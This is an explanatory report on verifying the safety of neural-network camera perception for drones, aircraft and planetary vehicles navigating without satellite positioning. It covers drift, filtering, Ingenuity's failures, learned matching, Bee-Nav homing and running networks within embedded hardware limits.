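# Safety verification of neural network perception for autonomous navigation on embedded hardware

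## What does navigating without satellites require, and when is it safe?

Safety verification of neural network perception means establishing whether a vehicle can rely on a neural network, a program trained on examples, to work out from camera images where it is or where to go. The vehicles are mostly drones and aircraft, with some spacecraft and ground robots. Verification matters most where satellite positioning is missing, because the camera then supplies much of the information that keeps the vehicle on course. It is also harder on a vehicle than in a data centre, because the network has to run on an embedded computer, a small built-in one with tight limits on power, memory and time.

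### Why satellite positioning fails

In satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes the American GPS), each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver that picks up at least four satellites can use the signals' arrival times to calculate its three coordinates and its clock error. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and roofs and bridge decks block them, so a drone in a warehouse or under a bridge gets a poor position estimate or none. Mars has no such satellites, and no magnetic field strong enough for a compass. Operators on Earth can't steer a vehicle there in real time either, because the communications delay is five minutes or more, according to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025).

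People also interfere with the signals on purpose. Jamming drowns them in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position, often with no warning. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed 49 flight information regions (the blocks into which states divide the world's airspace) as mainly affected in the 30 days to 25 November 2026, among them Ankara, Warsaw, Helsinki and Delhi. The list is based largely on the position quality that aircraft broadcast, so it indicates probable interference rather than confirmed attacks. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

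Airliners can navigate without satellites. When spoofing hit the Dallas area in 2022, pilots fell back on ground beacons and radar guidance, and the disruption delayed more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, stresses that the aircraft stays fully controllable throughout but the crew's workload increases. A small drone has no crew and usually no receiver for ground beacons, but it does have a camera. In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a pitching vessel using only its own cameras, motion sensors and electronics, as reported in Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026).

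### Odometry, drift and absolute fixes

A vehicle without satellite positioning can estimate its position by adding up its movements from a known starting point, which is called odometry. Visual odometry measures these movements with a camera. The software finds distinctive points in one image, finds them again in the next, and computes how the camera moved in between. A vehicle can also track its movements with accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. Summing these measurements over time gives its speed, orientation and position.

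Both methods drift, because each new position estimate includes the errors of all the earlier ones. Inertial drift grows fast. A constant accelerometer error *b* becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, so an error of 0.01 m/s² puts the vehicle 18 m off after one minute. Visual drift depends more on distance than on time. At 1.5 m of drift per 100 m, a 600 m flight ends about 9 m off if the error grows linearly, as it does when a height reading is always 1.5% too small. If the errors on each 100 m leg were random and independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 3.7 m (1.5 × √6). Errors of direction can be worse than either. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) reports that in tests of the navigation software for Ingenuity, the NASA helicopter that flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024, the orientation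 estimates drifted by about 1.5° after 120 seconds. A heading error of that size, held for 600 m, would put a vehicle almost 16 m to one side.

Better sensors slow drift, but removing it takes outside information, such as an absolute fix, which is a position estimate taken from a map or a known landmark. Suppose the drone in the example recognises a mapped building after 400 m and locates itself to within 1 m. Its error drops from 6 m to 1 m, and the last 200 m add about 3 m, so it finishes with an error of at most about 4 m. The Mars 2020 lander, which carried Ingenuity and the Perseverance rover, took such a fix during its descent by matching camera images to a map of the landing site. This cut position errors of up to 3,200 m to 40 m, according to *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), though the method needed a map of the site and assumed flat ground.

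Odometry and landmark fixes complement each other, and engineers have long used them together. Mourikis (2007) combined mapped landmarks with unmapped points tracked from image to image, and in a sounding rocket test the errors at touchdown were 6.4 m in position and 0.16 m/s in velocity. Odometry errors usually build up gradually, while a fix on the wrong landmark moves the position estimate to a false location in one step.

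### How a filter combines the sensors

Most of these vehicles combine their sensor measurements in a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's state and its uncertainty. The filter predicts each new state from the inertial measurements, which increases the uncertainty. Each time a camera or height measurement arrives, the filter shifts the prediction towards it by a fraction *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*) of the difference, where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the measurement.

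If a drone's predicted distance along its route is 100 m, give or take 3 m, and its camera measures 104 m, give or take 1 m, then *K* = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The new estimate is 103.6 m, with an uncertainty of about 0.95 m, slightly less than the camera's alone. But this estimate is reliable only if the stated uncertainties are right. If the drone is really at 100 m and the camera reports 110 m, again with a stated uncertainty of 1 m, the filter estimates 109 m. That estimate is wrong by 9 m, but its calculated uncertainty is still about 0.95 m. Much of the safety problem arises this way, because the uncertainty of a neural network's output is difficult to state accurately.

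A single camera cannot distinguish a small movement close to the ground from a large one far above it, because both shift the picture by the same number of pixels. Measuring height resolves the ambiguity. Ingenuity used a laser that measured the distance to the ground 50 times a second, alongside inertial sensors and a camera taking 30 images a second. An airliner can use barometric altitude. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* (Thys, Macabiau and colleagues) describes a landing system that combines barometric and inertial data with sightlines to runway landmarks. The landmarks' coordinates come from official aeronautical publications, so every sighting provides an absolute position fix.

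Navigating without satellites requires accurate timestamps as much as accurate measurements. Håvard Grip, chief pilot of the Ingenuity helicopter, describes a timing failure in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. For each image, the helicopter's software used the timestamp to predict where known surface features should appear, compared this with where they did appear, and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, velocity and orientation. About 54 seconds into the sixth flight, the system lost a single image, and every later image carried a wrong timestamp. Although the images themselves were fine, the software kept correcting for errors that did not exist, the controller reacted, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20°. It landed safely within about 5 m of its target, partly because the designers had left a wide stability margin and partly because the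 software stopped using camera images in the last phase of descent.

### What a neural network adds

In a system of this kind, a neural network can replace the hand-written step that turns an image into a measurement, or it can output a steering command directly. The network is a chain of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers *x* (for the first layer, the pixel values), multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and passes every result through a simple function. The most common function is ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear formula. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 4, and the inputs 1 and 4 into 0, because 2 − 4 − 1 is negative.

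Training sets the network's weights, starting from arbitrary values. It runs the network on images for which the correct answer is known, measures the perception error (the difference between the network's output and the correct answer), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this error, repeating these steps many thousands of times. This lowers the average error over the training images, but it doesn't limit the error on any particular image, especially one unlike the training images.

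### The computers on board

A network's weights take up memory, usually four bytes each in 32-bit format, and processing each image requires multiplying through all of them. The hardware a vehicle can carry therefore determines which networks it can run. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) compares the computing options for drones under 50 g with a larger module, and three of its entries show the range.

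| Computer | Kind | Power | Memory | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F4 | Microcontroller, common for flight control | 0.1 W | 192 kB | Under 0.5 billion |
| GAP8 | Low-power chip with eight parallel cores | 0.086 W | 512 kB | 20 billion |
| Jetson TX2 | Module with a graphics processor | 7.5 W | 8 GB | 1,300 billion |

Larger drones and ground robots can carry Nvidia's newer Jetson modules, such as the AGX Orin, which draws 15 to 60 W and has up to 64 GB of memory. The classes of hardware differ more in memory than in speed. The TX2 is 65 times as fast as the GAP8 but has about 16,000 times the memory. A network of ten million weights, modest by current standards, needs 40 MB. That fits easily on any Jetson but is almost 80 times what the GAP8 can hold without slower external memory.

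On the smallest drones, a processor board's weight reduces flight time more than the electricity it uses. Zango and Lan cite measurements in which a 4.4 g board carrying the GAP8 raised the drone's electronic power consumption by about 1.5% but cut flight time by 22%, from roughly 440 to 340 seconds, mainly because the rotors had to lift the extra weight.

### Ingenuity's last flight

The last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity is the best-documented case of camera navigation failing in service. NASA designed the helicopter for up to five flights in 30 days, and it made 72 in almost three years. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, describes the flight on 18 January 2024, which was planned as a short vertical hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after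 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact, and images later showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

Investigators think Ingenuity most likely crashed because the ground had too little texture for its navigation software to track. The software was designed for flat, pebbly terrain, but the helicopter had reached a field of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. In their account, the velocity estimate went wrong and Ingenuity touched down on a slope while moving fast sideways. The sudden pitch and roll then overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped. JPL says other scenarios also fit the data. SpaceNews reported from the team's briefing that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous flight may have contributed.

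Terrain with few visual features was a known hazard. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that sand had already caused visual odometry to fail on Mars rovers, in some cases completely. More recently, the navigation system had struggled on Flight 70 and, on Flight 71, triggered an emergency landing at a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s.

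Ingenuity's vision software used hand-written algorithms rather than a neural network. Slides from a JPL seminar show that an algorithm called FAST picked out corner-like points and another called KLT followed small patches of pixels around them. A neural network would not obviously have done better, since smooth sand gives any method little visual detail to use. It might also have made the failure harder to notice. A feature tracker yields a count of the features it has found, and a low count is a warning, whereas a network trained to turn images into velocities produces a velocity even for an image of blank sand.

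### What "safe" means

Safety here is a property of the vehicle: the aircraft stays on the runway, the drone hits nothing. It is different from a good average record, such as seventy-one flights without a crash. Engineers list the unsafe states and require that the vehicle never enter one, or enter one only with a stated tiny probability, from any permitted start and under any permitted conditions. Those conditions are the operational design domain. *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, does not use the term but gives a good example: horizontal wind up to 9 m/s, gusts up to 3.5 m/s, a landing slope of at most 10°, and terrain whose height varies by about a tenth of the flight height. It also sets limits for a safe touchdown, including a sideways speed of at most 0.5 m/s. Flight 71 landed at five times that speed. The crash does not refute the original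 safety case, because the steep ripples lay outside the domain for which the team had designed the system, but it does show how easily a successful vehicle can end up operating outside its stated conditions.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this property. Suppose a network's position error is 0.4 m on 999 images and 100 m on the thousandth. The average error is only about 0.5 m, but at 30 images a second, a 100 m error occurs about every 33 seconds. Whether it does harm depends on the closed loop, the cycle in which an image determines a control action, which moves the vehicle and changes the next image. A filter may suppress a single large error, but a steady half-metre error can take a vehicle off a narrow path if it is always in the same direction, which the average does not show.

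Civil aviation derives its navigation requirements from an acceptable risk of an accident. Thys and colleagues start from a 10⁻⁸ probability of losing the aircraft per landing approach. Assuming about ten incidents for every catastrophe, they allow a 10⁻⁷ probability of an incident, split equally between navigation outages and misleading positions. Crews fail to recover from one in 2,000 outages, but from one in 7 misleading positions. The permitted probability per approach is therefore 10⁻⁴ for an outage, but only 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a dangerously wrong position without a timely warning. Such undetected errors must be nearly 300 times rarer than outages, which is a difficult standard for a neural network that always returns an answer.

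Engineers can support a safety claim in several ways, including proof and testing. A proof is a mathematical argument that covers every case in a precisely defined set, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a set amount per pixel. It does not cover anything outside that set, including ways the real camera or aircraft differs from the mathematical model. A test runs the actual system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases. Tests can expose faults that no model includes, but passing them is evidence only about the cases tried and others those cases fairly represent.

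A runtime monitor checks during flight whether the current output can be trusted and switches to a fallback if it cannot. Ingenuity had one for its navigation computer, a phone processor that was not guaranteed to produce outputs on time. Grip and colleagues explain that if 50 consecutive updates, a tenth of a second's worth, failed to arrive, a separate flight computer switched to a simpler estimate from inertial and laser data and began an emergency landing. This kind of monitor detects missing updates but would not detect a wrong update that arrived on time. It also needs a fallback that works without the camera. Ingenuity had no such fallback over featureless sand, because its response to trouble was to land, and landing gently required a sideways velocity estimate that the camera could no longer supply.

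## How do neural networks find a vehicle's position or path from camera images?

Designers can give a neural network a small part of the navigation task or nearly all of it. At one extreme, the network only finds the same physical points in two images, and conventional geometric methods handle the remaining steps. At the other, it converts an image directly into a steering command. The choice matters for safety because it determines which intermediate results engineers can check against ground truth.

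### Finding and matching points

A learned front end uses neural networks, instead of hand-written algorithms like Ingenuity's, to find distinctive points, match them between images, or do both. A common pairing is SuperPoint, which finds the points, and LightGlue, which matches them.

For each image, SuperPoint outputs a set of pixel positions and, for each position, a descriptor, which is a list of 256 numbers that describes the point's surroundings. The same physical point should get a similar list in another image. Such a network is hard to train because nobody can say which points it should find. DeTone, Malisiewicz and Rabinovich (2017), in *SuperPoint*, call the notion of such a point "semantically ill-defined", unlike that of a person's left ankle. They first trained a detector on computer-drawn triangles, cubes, checkerboards and stars, whose corners are unambiguous. On noisy images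 of these shapes, its average precision was 0.97 out of 1, against 0.21 for the best of three classical detectors. On photographs, however, it was worse than the classical detectors at finding the same points again from a new viewpoint. The researchers therefore warped each photograph at random about a hundred times, as if the camera had moved, ran the detector on every copy, and mapped the detections back onto the original. They averaged these detections to produce the training labels for the final network.

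LightGlue takes the points and descriptors from two images and outputs a list of pairs. Lindenberger, Sarlin and Pollefeys (2023), in *LightGlue*, built it from layers that adjust each point's descriptor using the other points in both images. For every possible pair it then computes a score

*P* = *σ*₁ × *σ*₂ × *a* × *b*

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ estimate how likely each point is to appear in the other image at all, and *a* and *b* compare the pair's similarity with that of the alternatives in each image. If both points are probably visible (0.9 each) and clearly each other's best partner (0.95 each), *P* is about 0.73. If a rock hides one of them and its *σ* falls to 0.05, *P* drops to 0.04. The software keeps a pair only if *P* exceeds a threshold and is the highest score for both points.

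LightGlue can also stop early. After each layer, a small extra network outputs a "confidence" for every point, and the remaining layers do not run once enough points have high confidence. Lindenberger and colleagues trained this network to predict whether a layer's answer matches the last layer's, so a high value indicates that further computation would not change the match. The match may still be wrong, so the confidence is unsuitable as a safety check. Early stopping also means that difficult image pairs take longest to process.

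Classical software handles the remaining steps. The rover system in *Full Stack Navigation, Mapping, and Planning for the Lunar Autonomy Challenge* (2026) matches left and right camera images to triangulate distances, successive images to measure movement, and current images with much older ones to recognise places it has already visited. Since some matches are always wrong, such software commonly uses RANSAC, which repeatedly picks a few matches at random, computes the camera movement they imply, and counts how many other matches agree. It then keeps the movement with the most support. If half the matches are wrong, a random sample of three is entirely correct one time in eight, so 35 samples have a 99% chance of including at least one that is entirely correct. RANSAC fails when the wrong matches agree with each other, for example because a moving object fills much of the picture or a pattern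 on the ground repeats.

The learned parts can also fail. *DL-VINS-Factory* (2026) compares several front ends on a sequence in which the camera's view becomes almost completely blocked. When classical patch tracking followed points found by a learned detector, the position error was 1.5 m with ALIKED and 2.8 m with SuperPoint. When the learned matcher LightGlue was used instead of patch tracking, the error rose to 6.5 m with ALIKED and to about 5 m with SuperPoint, the level counted as failure in the comparison. Patch tracking can use the faint structure that remains in view, while LightGlue needs distinctive descriptors. Because this is one extreme sequence, the result shows a way that learned matching can fail, but not which method is better in general.

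In tests for lunar rovers, lighting changed the accuracy of classical detectors much more than that of SuperPoint, a learned detector, according to *Evaluation of Front-End Feature Matching for Lunar Visual SLAM* (2026). The paper recommends SuperPoint with LightGlue for a rover that has a graphics processor. Together they took 16 ms per frame on the test computer, but the researchers did not test rover-class processors. The paper also warns that results on synthetic images alone do not establish which method will do better on real rover images. SuperPoint can also run on much smaller computers. *Efficient and Accurate Downfacing Visual Inertial Odometry* (2025) describes a version that stores its numbers in 8 bits and runs on the GAP9, a successor to the GAP8.

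### Estimating movement, with an uncertainty

A network can also do the whole of visual odometry, taking successive images and outputting the camera's movement between them as three distances and three angles. To use this movement, a Kalman filter also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. According to Chiu, Daruna and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Learning Aided GPS-Denied Navigation Using Uncertainty Estimation through Deep Neural Networks*, networks can estimate movement more accurately than traditional techniques, but the main obstacle is that they don't provide a reliable uncertainty estimate.

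One common remedy is to train the network to output a standard deviation *σ* with each estimate. For an error *e*, training minimises the penalty *e*²/*σ*² + ln *σ*². If the error is 2 m, a *σ* of 0.5 m gives a penalty of 14.6, 8 m gives 4.2, and 2 m gives 2.4, the lowest possible. The penalty therefore favours an accurate *σ*, but only on the training images. On an unfamiliar kind of image, the network extrapolates *σ* just as it extrapolates the movement estimate.

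Chiu and colleagues calculate the uncertainty instead. They treat the network's layers like successive time steps in a conventional estimator and carry the uncertainty of the input to the output. They report that the calculated uncertainty was within 3.6% of the truth, and that a small wheeled robot using the method drifted by 0.1% to 1% of the distance travelled, including in featureless indoor places where traditional systems typically fail. The calculation covers noise in the input, but it may not reveal that the network has learned the wrong function, because it uses that same function to calculate the uncertainty.

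*MAC-I²* (2026) keeps more of the geometry. Its network estimates an uncertainty for each matched point, and conventional mathematics converts these into an uncertainty for the camera's movement. Although the network was trained only on synthetic images, its estimated uncertainties closely followed the actual errors on EuRoC, a set of recordings from a small drone. *LBDU-VIO* (Guo, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies learning to the inertial sensors, with one network predicting how their biases change and another how noisy they are at each moment. On EuRoC recordings with a 10-second loss of vision, its mean position error was 25% lower than that of a standard filter. Both results are encouraging, but they come from recordings, not closed-loop flight.

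### Matching the view to a map

A satellite image or map can supply the absolute position fix that removes drift. In *Towards Offline Navigation for Small UAVs Using Lightweight CNNs and Satellite Maps* (Kempf, Umansky and Kochersberger, 2026), the drone stores a satellite image of the area. Software uses the Kalman filter's current position estimate to crop the part that the camera should be seeing. Three small networks each compare this crop with the camera image and output the drone's north–south and east–west offset from the estimated position, with an uncertainty. The software averages the three outputs and adds the variance among them to the average of the variances they output, so disagreement increases the uncertainty. The filter uses the result as a position measurement unless it lies more than five standard deviations from the prediction.

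In simulated flights over Virginia farmland at a height of 120 m, 95% of the position errors were below about 5.1 m without satellite positioning. The networks were overconfident throughout, even though they were trained with a penalty of the kind described above. In another simulated flight, partly over forest, the position estimate diverged after about 370 seconds. Over the trees, the networks gave larger uncertainties, so the filter relied more on its own motion predictions. The predictions and the networks' measurements then became wrong together, and because they agreed with each other, the filter did not reject the measurements. The design cannot search the whole map, because the networks were trained on offsets of at most 10 m in each direction. If the estimate is further off than that, the networks are working outside their training.

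Other systems match individual points. *AeroMap3D* (Deng and Sentis, 2026) first estimates the difference in scale and heading between the drone's image and the map, so that a general-purpose matching network can compare the two. A terrain model then gives each matched map point a height. This model describes bare ground, so a match on a rooftop would have the wrong height. The system therefore uses OpenStreetMap, a public map, to discard unreliable matches, then computes the camera's position and orientation from the remaining matches.

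Occasional wrong position fixes may matter more than steady drift. *Evolution of Robust Navigation Towards the Aerial Environment* (García Samartín, Ferrero Micó et al., 2026) combined map matching, visual odometry and inertial sensors in one filter and simulated flights of 5 to 6.5 km. The typical position error was 32 m without satellite positioning and 15 m with it. The error rose from 23 m at an altitude of 1,000 m to 44 m at 3,000 m, where each pixel covers more ground. It did not grow steadily with time, and the researchers attribute much of it to sporadic mismatches. Real flights would probably be harder, because the simulation assumed flat ground, clear weather and a camera that always pointed straight down.

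A system can avoid some false position fixes by withholding doubtful ones. *SASGeo* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes matching roads, buildings and waterways, which change less than the colours and textures in images. These features can still be ambiguous, since a straight road may stay the same for decades and look like many other roads. The paper's rule is to accept a fix only if its probability of being false is below *C*ₘ/(*C*ₘ + *C*f), where *C*ₘ is the loss from rejecting a correct fix and *C*f the loss from accepting a false one. If accepting a false fix causes 99 times as much loss as rejecting a correct one, the threshold is 1%.

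The rule needs a trustworthy probability, which the researchers have not yet produced. They tested the matching on 220 artificial map fragments, each with ten candidate locations chosen to look alike. They found the right location 59% of the time by comparing overall descriptions of the fragments, and about 95% of the time by comparing the layout of their features. The remaining error rate of about 5% is for deliberately hard cases, but the test began with perfect map layers instead of camera images.

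A real system has to extract those layers from photographs, usually by segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as, for example, building or not building. Ertan, Tokluoglu and Ozturk (2026), in *Compact Convolutional Segmentation for Visual Landmark Extraction in GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation*, trained a compact network to do this. On 26 test images, it found only 8% of the building pixels. They also report a 13% overlap between predicted and true buildings, which cannot be right if both figures describe the same pixels, because the overlap cannot exceed the share found. By either figure, the network is far from usable for navigation, and they present it as a feasibility study.

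### Locating a known object

A vehicle approaching a runway, a ship's deck or a spacecraft of known shape can use it as a landmark. The network outputs the pixel positions of named points on the object, such as the four corners of a runway. Classical software then solves the perspective-n-point problem, which means finding the position and orientation from which a camera would see these points at these pixels. Each point provides two equations, one horizontal and one vertical, and the camera's pose has six unknowns. Three points therefore narrow the pose down to a few possibilities, and a fourth normally leaves one.

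How far a pixel error shifts the computed position depends on the error's direction and the distance to the runway. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the near edge of a 45 m wide runway, seen from straight ahead at 1,500 m, is 2,000 × 45/1,500 = 60 pixels wide. If the network places the two corners one pixel too far apart, the computed distance is about 25 m too short. If it shifts both corners one pixel sideways, the lateral error is only 0.75 m. At 3,000 m, the edge is 30 pixels wide, and the same one-pixel error in width changes the computed distance by about 100 m, four times as much.

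Four corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, so the software can check the answer by projecting the runway back into the image and comparing the corners. This check reveals a single misplaced corner if the error is large enough, but not a mistake that preserves the object's shape, such as picking a parallel runway or confusing one side of a symmetrical spacecraft with the other. A network designed to always output four corners will also do so when fog hides the runway.

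### Steering straight from the image

Some networks steer a vehicle without estimating its position. DroNet, which researchers at the University of Zurich published in 2018, takes a single camera image and outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision. Simple software smooths the steering and slows the drone as the collision probability rises. The researchers trained DroNet on recordings from cars and bicycles, and later versions run on chips as small as the GAP8. Even smaller networks can work for limited tasks. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars et al., 2026) cites a 9 kB network that turned images into left or right commands and guided a robot home from up to 18 m away outdoors.

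Because of how it is trained, a network that outputs steering directly can average two safe paths into an unsafe one. Suppose a tree stands directly ahead, and half of the recorded drivers steered 30° left around it while the other half steered 30° right. A network trained to minimise the average squared error achieves the lowest error by outputting the mean, 0°, which leads into the tree. DroNet's separate collision output may still stop the drone, but avoiding the crash then depends on that output being correct.

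### What engineers can check

The designs differ in whether their outputs have a true value, and in how hard it is to obtain.

| Network output | True value | How engineers can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Points to track | None, since many sets of points would do | – |
| Matched points | Whether both pixels show the same physical point | Scenes with known depth and camera movement |
| Movement between images | The actual movement | Motion-capture cameras or precise satellite positioning |
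| Position on a map | The actual position | Satellite positioning recorded on a test flight |
| Corners of a runway | Their correct pixel positions | Surveyed coordinates and the camera's known pose |
| Steering command | None, since several commands may be safe | – |

When a network's output has a true value to compare against, engineers can write a specification, such as "every corner within two pixels", and test the network against it without flying. They can also calculate how a two-pixel error affects the position estimate and whether the controller tolerates it. For a steering command, they can specify partial rules, such as that the drone must not turn left when there is a wall on its left. Whether a series of commands is safe depends on the vehicle's speed, its earlier commands and what comes into view next, so judging it requires analyzing the network and vehicle together in a closed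 loop.

A system that uses more classical software can still have parts that engineers cannot check directly. The geometry after SuperPoint is entirely conventional, but there is no correct set of points to compare SuperPoint's choice against. Engineers can check the matches and the final movement estimate instead.

### Bee-Nav

Bee-Nav, which Ou and colleagues developed at Delft University of Technology, uses a tiny neural network to guide a small drone back to its starting point. The network takes a panoramic image and outputs a home vector, the position of home relative to the drone in metres. The design imitates honeybees, which make short learning flights around the hive before they travel further.

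The drone first makes a learning flight, flying widening loops around home and taking images at 36 points. The loops extend up to about 2.5 m from home in a small arena or 6 m in larger outdoor areas. The drone tracks its position by odometry, using a downward-facing motion sensor, a laser height sensor and gyroscopes, but no compass. The odometry supplies the training labels. If it puts the drone 3 m east and 4 m north of home, facing north, the label places home "4 m behind, 3 m to the left". Software also rotates each panorama in one-degree steps and adjusts the label to match, so 36 images yield almost 13,000 training examples. The researchers mostly trained the network on a laptop after the flight, but the drone's own computer, a Raspberry Pi 4, could also train it.

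Odometry drift makes the labels slightly wrong, an effect Ou and colleagues analyse in their supplement. A heading error of 5° turns the home vector by 5° at any distance, while a position error matters most near home. A 1 m sideways error changes the direction by about 6° from 10 m away, but by 27° from 2 m away. A network trained on such labels sends the drone home along a winding path, but the learning flight is short, so the errors stay small enough for the drone to arrive.

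After the learning flight, the drone can travel far beyond the area it has learned. To return, it first flies straight to where odometry places home. It then takes an image, turns in the direction of the network's home vector and moves forward by 0.1 m plus 13% of the estimated distance, for example 0.75 m if home seems to be 5 m away. It repeats this process with a new image each time, so one inaccurate vector does limited harm, and the approach generally works as long as the direction is less than 90° off. The odometry must, however, bring the drone back to the learned area or close to it. In simulations with the drone's measured odometry noise, a learned area of 3.84% of the total flight area was large enough for odometry to bring the drone back into it on 99% of returns. With a more precise odometry method that includes a compass, 0.24% was enough.

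The smaller of the two Bee-Nav networks has 868 weights and takes up 3.4 kB. The larger has 10,820 weights and takes up 42 kB. When the researchers ran ORB-SLAM2, a popular mapping program, in one of their test halls, its map took up about 600 MB. This comparison somewhat overstates Bee-Nav's advantage, because a full map lets a robot travel between any two places on it, whereas Bee-Nav only guides it home.

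In a 10 × 10 m indoor arena, the drone came within 0.5 m of home in all 48 visual homing flights, eight for each of six combinations of network and training method. In tests of the full sequence of outward flight, return by odometry and visual homing, the drone with the smaller network succeeded in 100% of flights of 30 to 110 m, indoors and outdoors. With the larger network, it succeeded in 70% of flights of 200 to 600 m on a large open field.

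That 70% success rate combines flights in different winds. On flights of 200 to 330 m, the drone succeeded 80% of the time on calmer days and 50% of the time in strong winds, which averaged above 5 m/s with gusts above 10 m/s. The wind tilted the drone by up to 30°, which distorted the panorama, and sun glare also interfered. Three flights failed, which implies about ten in total, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The field had so few nearby features that the researchers placed a pole and other objects around home as landmarks. They ended each flight once the drone was close enough to home, so recognising the spot and landing on it remain to be solved. In *Honeybees teach drones how to navigate*, an article from Delft's drone laboratory, MAVLab, Ou says the system "needs to become more robust in real-world conditions".

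A network can achieve a low error by relying on a false cue. If the drone flies a simple spiral, home is always on the same side of it, so the network could infer the direction of home from the drone's own antenna, which is visible in every panorama. Bee-Nav therefore alternates the direction of its loops. In an arena with few visual features, networks trained on these loops had an average direction error of 6.7°, against 17.2° for networks trained on a spiral. With plenty of features, the networks trained on a spiral did slightly better, at 6.9° against 8.3°.

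To find out what such a network can learn in principle, Ou and colleagues analysed a simplified world in which landmarks are points on a flat plane and the network receives their relative positions instead of images. Given a compass and one landmark 3 m east and 3 m north of home, the network learned exactly the formula one would write by hand. This formula subtracts (3, 3) from the landmark's position relative to the robot, which gives the vector home. It works equally well outside the training area.

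Without a compass, a robot that sees a single landmark can tell its distance from the landmark but not which side it is on. The network's output is then a compromise, as in the steering example. For a landmark in the corner of the training area, 14.1 m from home, the researchers calculated that pointing to a spot 40/π, or about 12.7 m, from the landmark gives the smallest average squared error. The trained network did point to that distance, so a robot following it would never quite reach home. Two distinguishable landmarks solve the problem, because the line between them acts as a compass. Three identical landmarks can also be enough, but if they form an equilateral triangle, the network can only point to the middle.

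The researchers reproduced these results with simulated images of coloured cylinders. They call the analysis a first step, and it is still unknown which features the flying network uses in real images.

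## How do latency, model size and accuracy trade against each other on small computers?

Bee-Nav's networks are tiny because their task is narrow. Networks that recognise obstacles or measure distances in unfamiliar surroundings usually have hundreds of thousands or millions of weights, so they take longer to run on a small computer. The time from feeding in an image to getting the output is called the inference latency. Engineers can reduce it by shrinking the network, but this often makes it less accurate. The safest compromise between latency and accuracy depends largely on how fast the vehicle moves.

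### What a network costs to run

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. In a convolutional layer, the most common kind for images, a small filter slides across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. If the filter is *k* × *k* pixels, the layer has *C*ᵢₙ input channels (values per pixel), and its output has *C*ₒᵤₜ channels of *H* × *W* pixels, it needs

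*H* × *W* × *C*ₒᵤₜ × *C*ᵢₙ × *k*²

A convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 filter, 32 channels in and out, and a 50 × 50 output performs 23 million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) with only 9,216 weights. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output and uses each weight once per image, so it can fill the memory while adding little arithmetic.

Moving data also takes time. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (Carboni, Cereda and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory of a small drone with a GAP9 chip. The processor cores can read the fastest memory, 128 kB, in about one clock cycle, but reading the chip's other 1.5 MB takes about 100 cycles longer. A separate 32 MB memory chip delivers 370 MB per second, about 35 times slower than the on-chip memory.

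In *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates*, Carlotti, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a drone-racing network with 6 million weights and 318 million MACs on the GAP9 in 30.4 ms per image. At the chip's peak rate of 150 MACs per cycle and 370 million cycles per second, the arithmetic alone would take less than 6 ms. Memory traffic probably explains much of the difference, because at one byte each the weights need four times the 1.5 MB available on the chip, and fetching all of them from outside takes about 16 ms.

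Even a single layer can be too big for the fastest memory. An output of 100 × 100 pixels with 32 one-byte channels takes up 320 kB, five times the 64 kB of fast memory on the older GAP8. Software therefore splits the layer into tiles, such as strips of a few rows, and loads the next tile while the cores process the current one. Neighbouring strips have to overlap slightly because a 3 × 3 filter also uses the rows just above and below. Tiling saves time without reducing accuracy, because the network's output doesn't change.

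### Quantization and other ways to shrink a network

Quantization stores each number as an integer with fewer bits. For a value *t* between *α* and *β*, an *N*-bit integer *q* follows from

*q* = round((*t* − *α*)/*ε*), where *ε* = (*β* − *α*)/(2ᴺ − 1)

and the network then uses *α* + *εq* in place of *t*. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With 8 bits, the step *ε* is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 159, which stands for 0.1235. With 4 bits, the step is 1/15 and the same weight becomes 9, which stands for 0.1. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others, because it widens the range that the integers have to cover.

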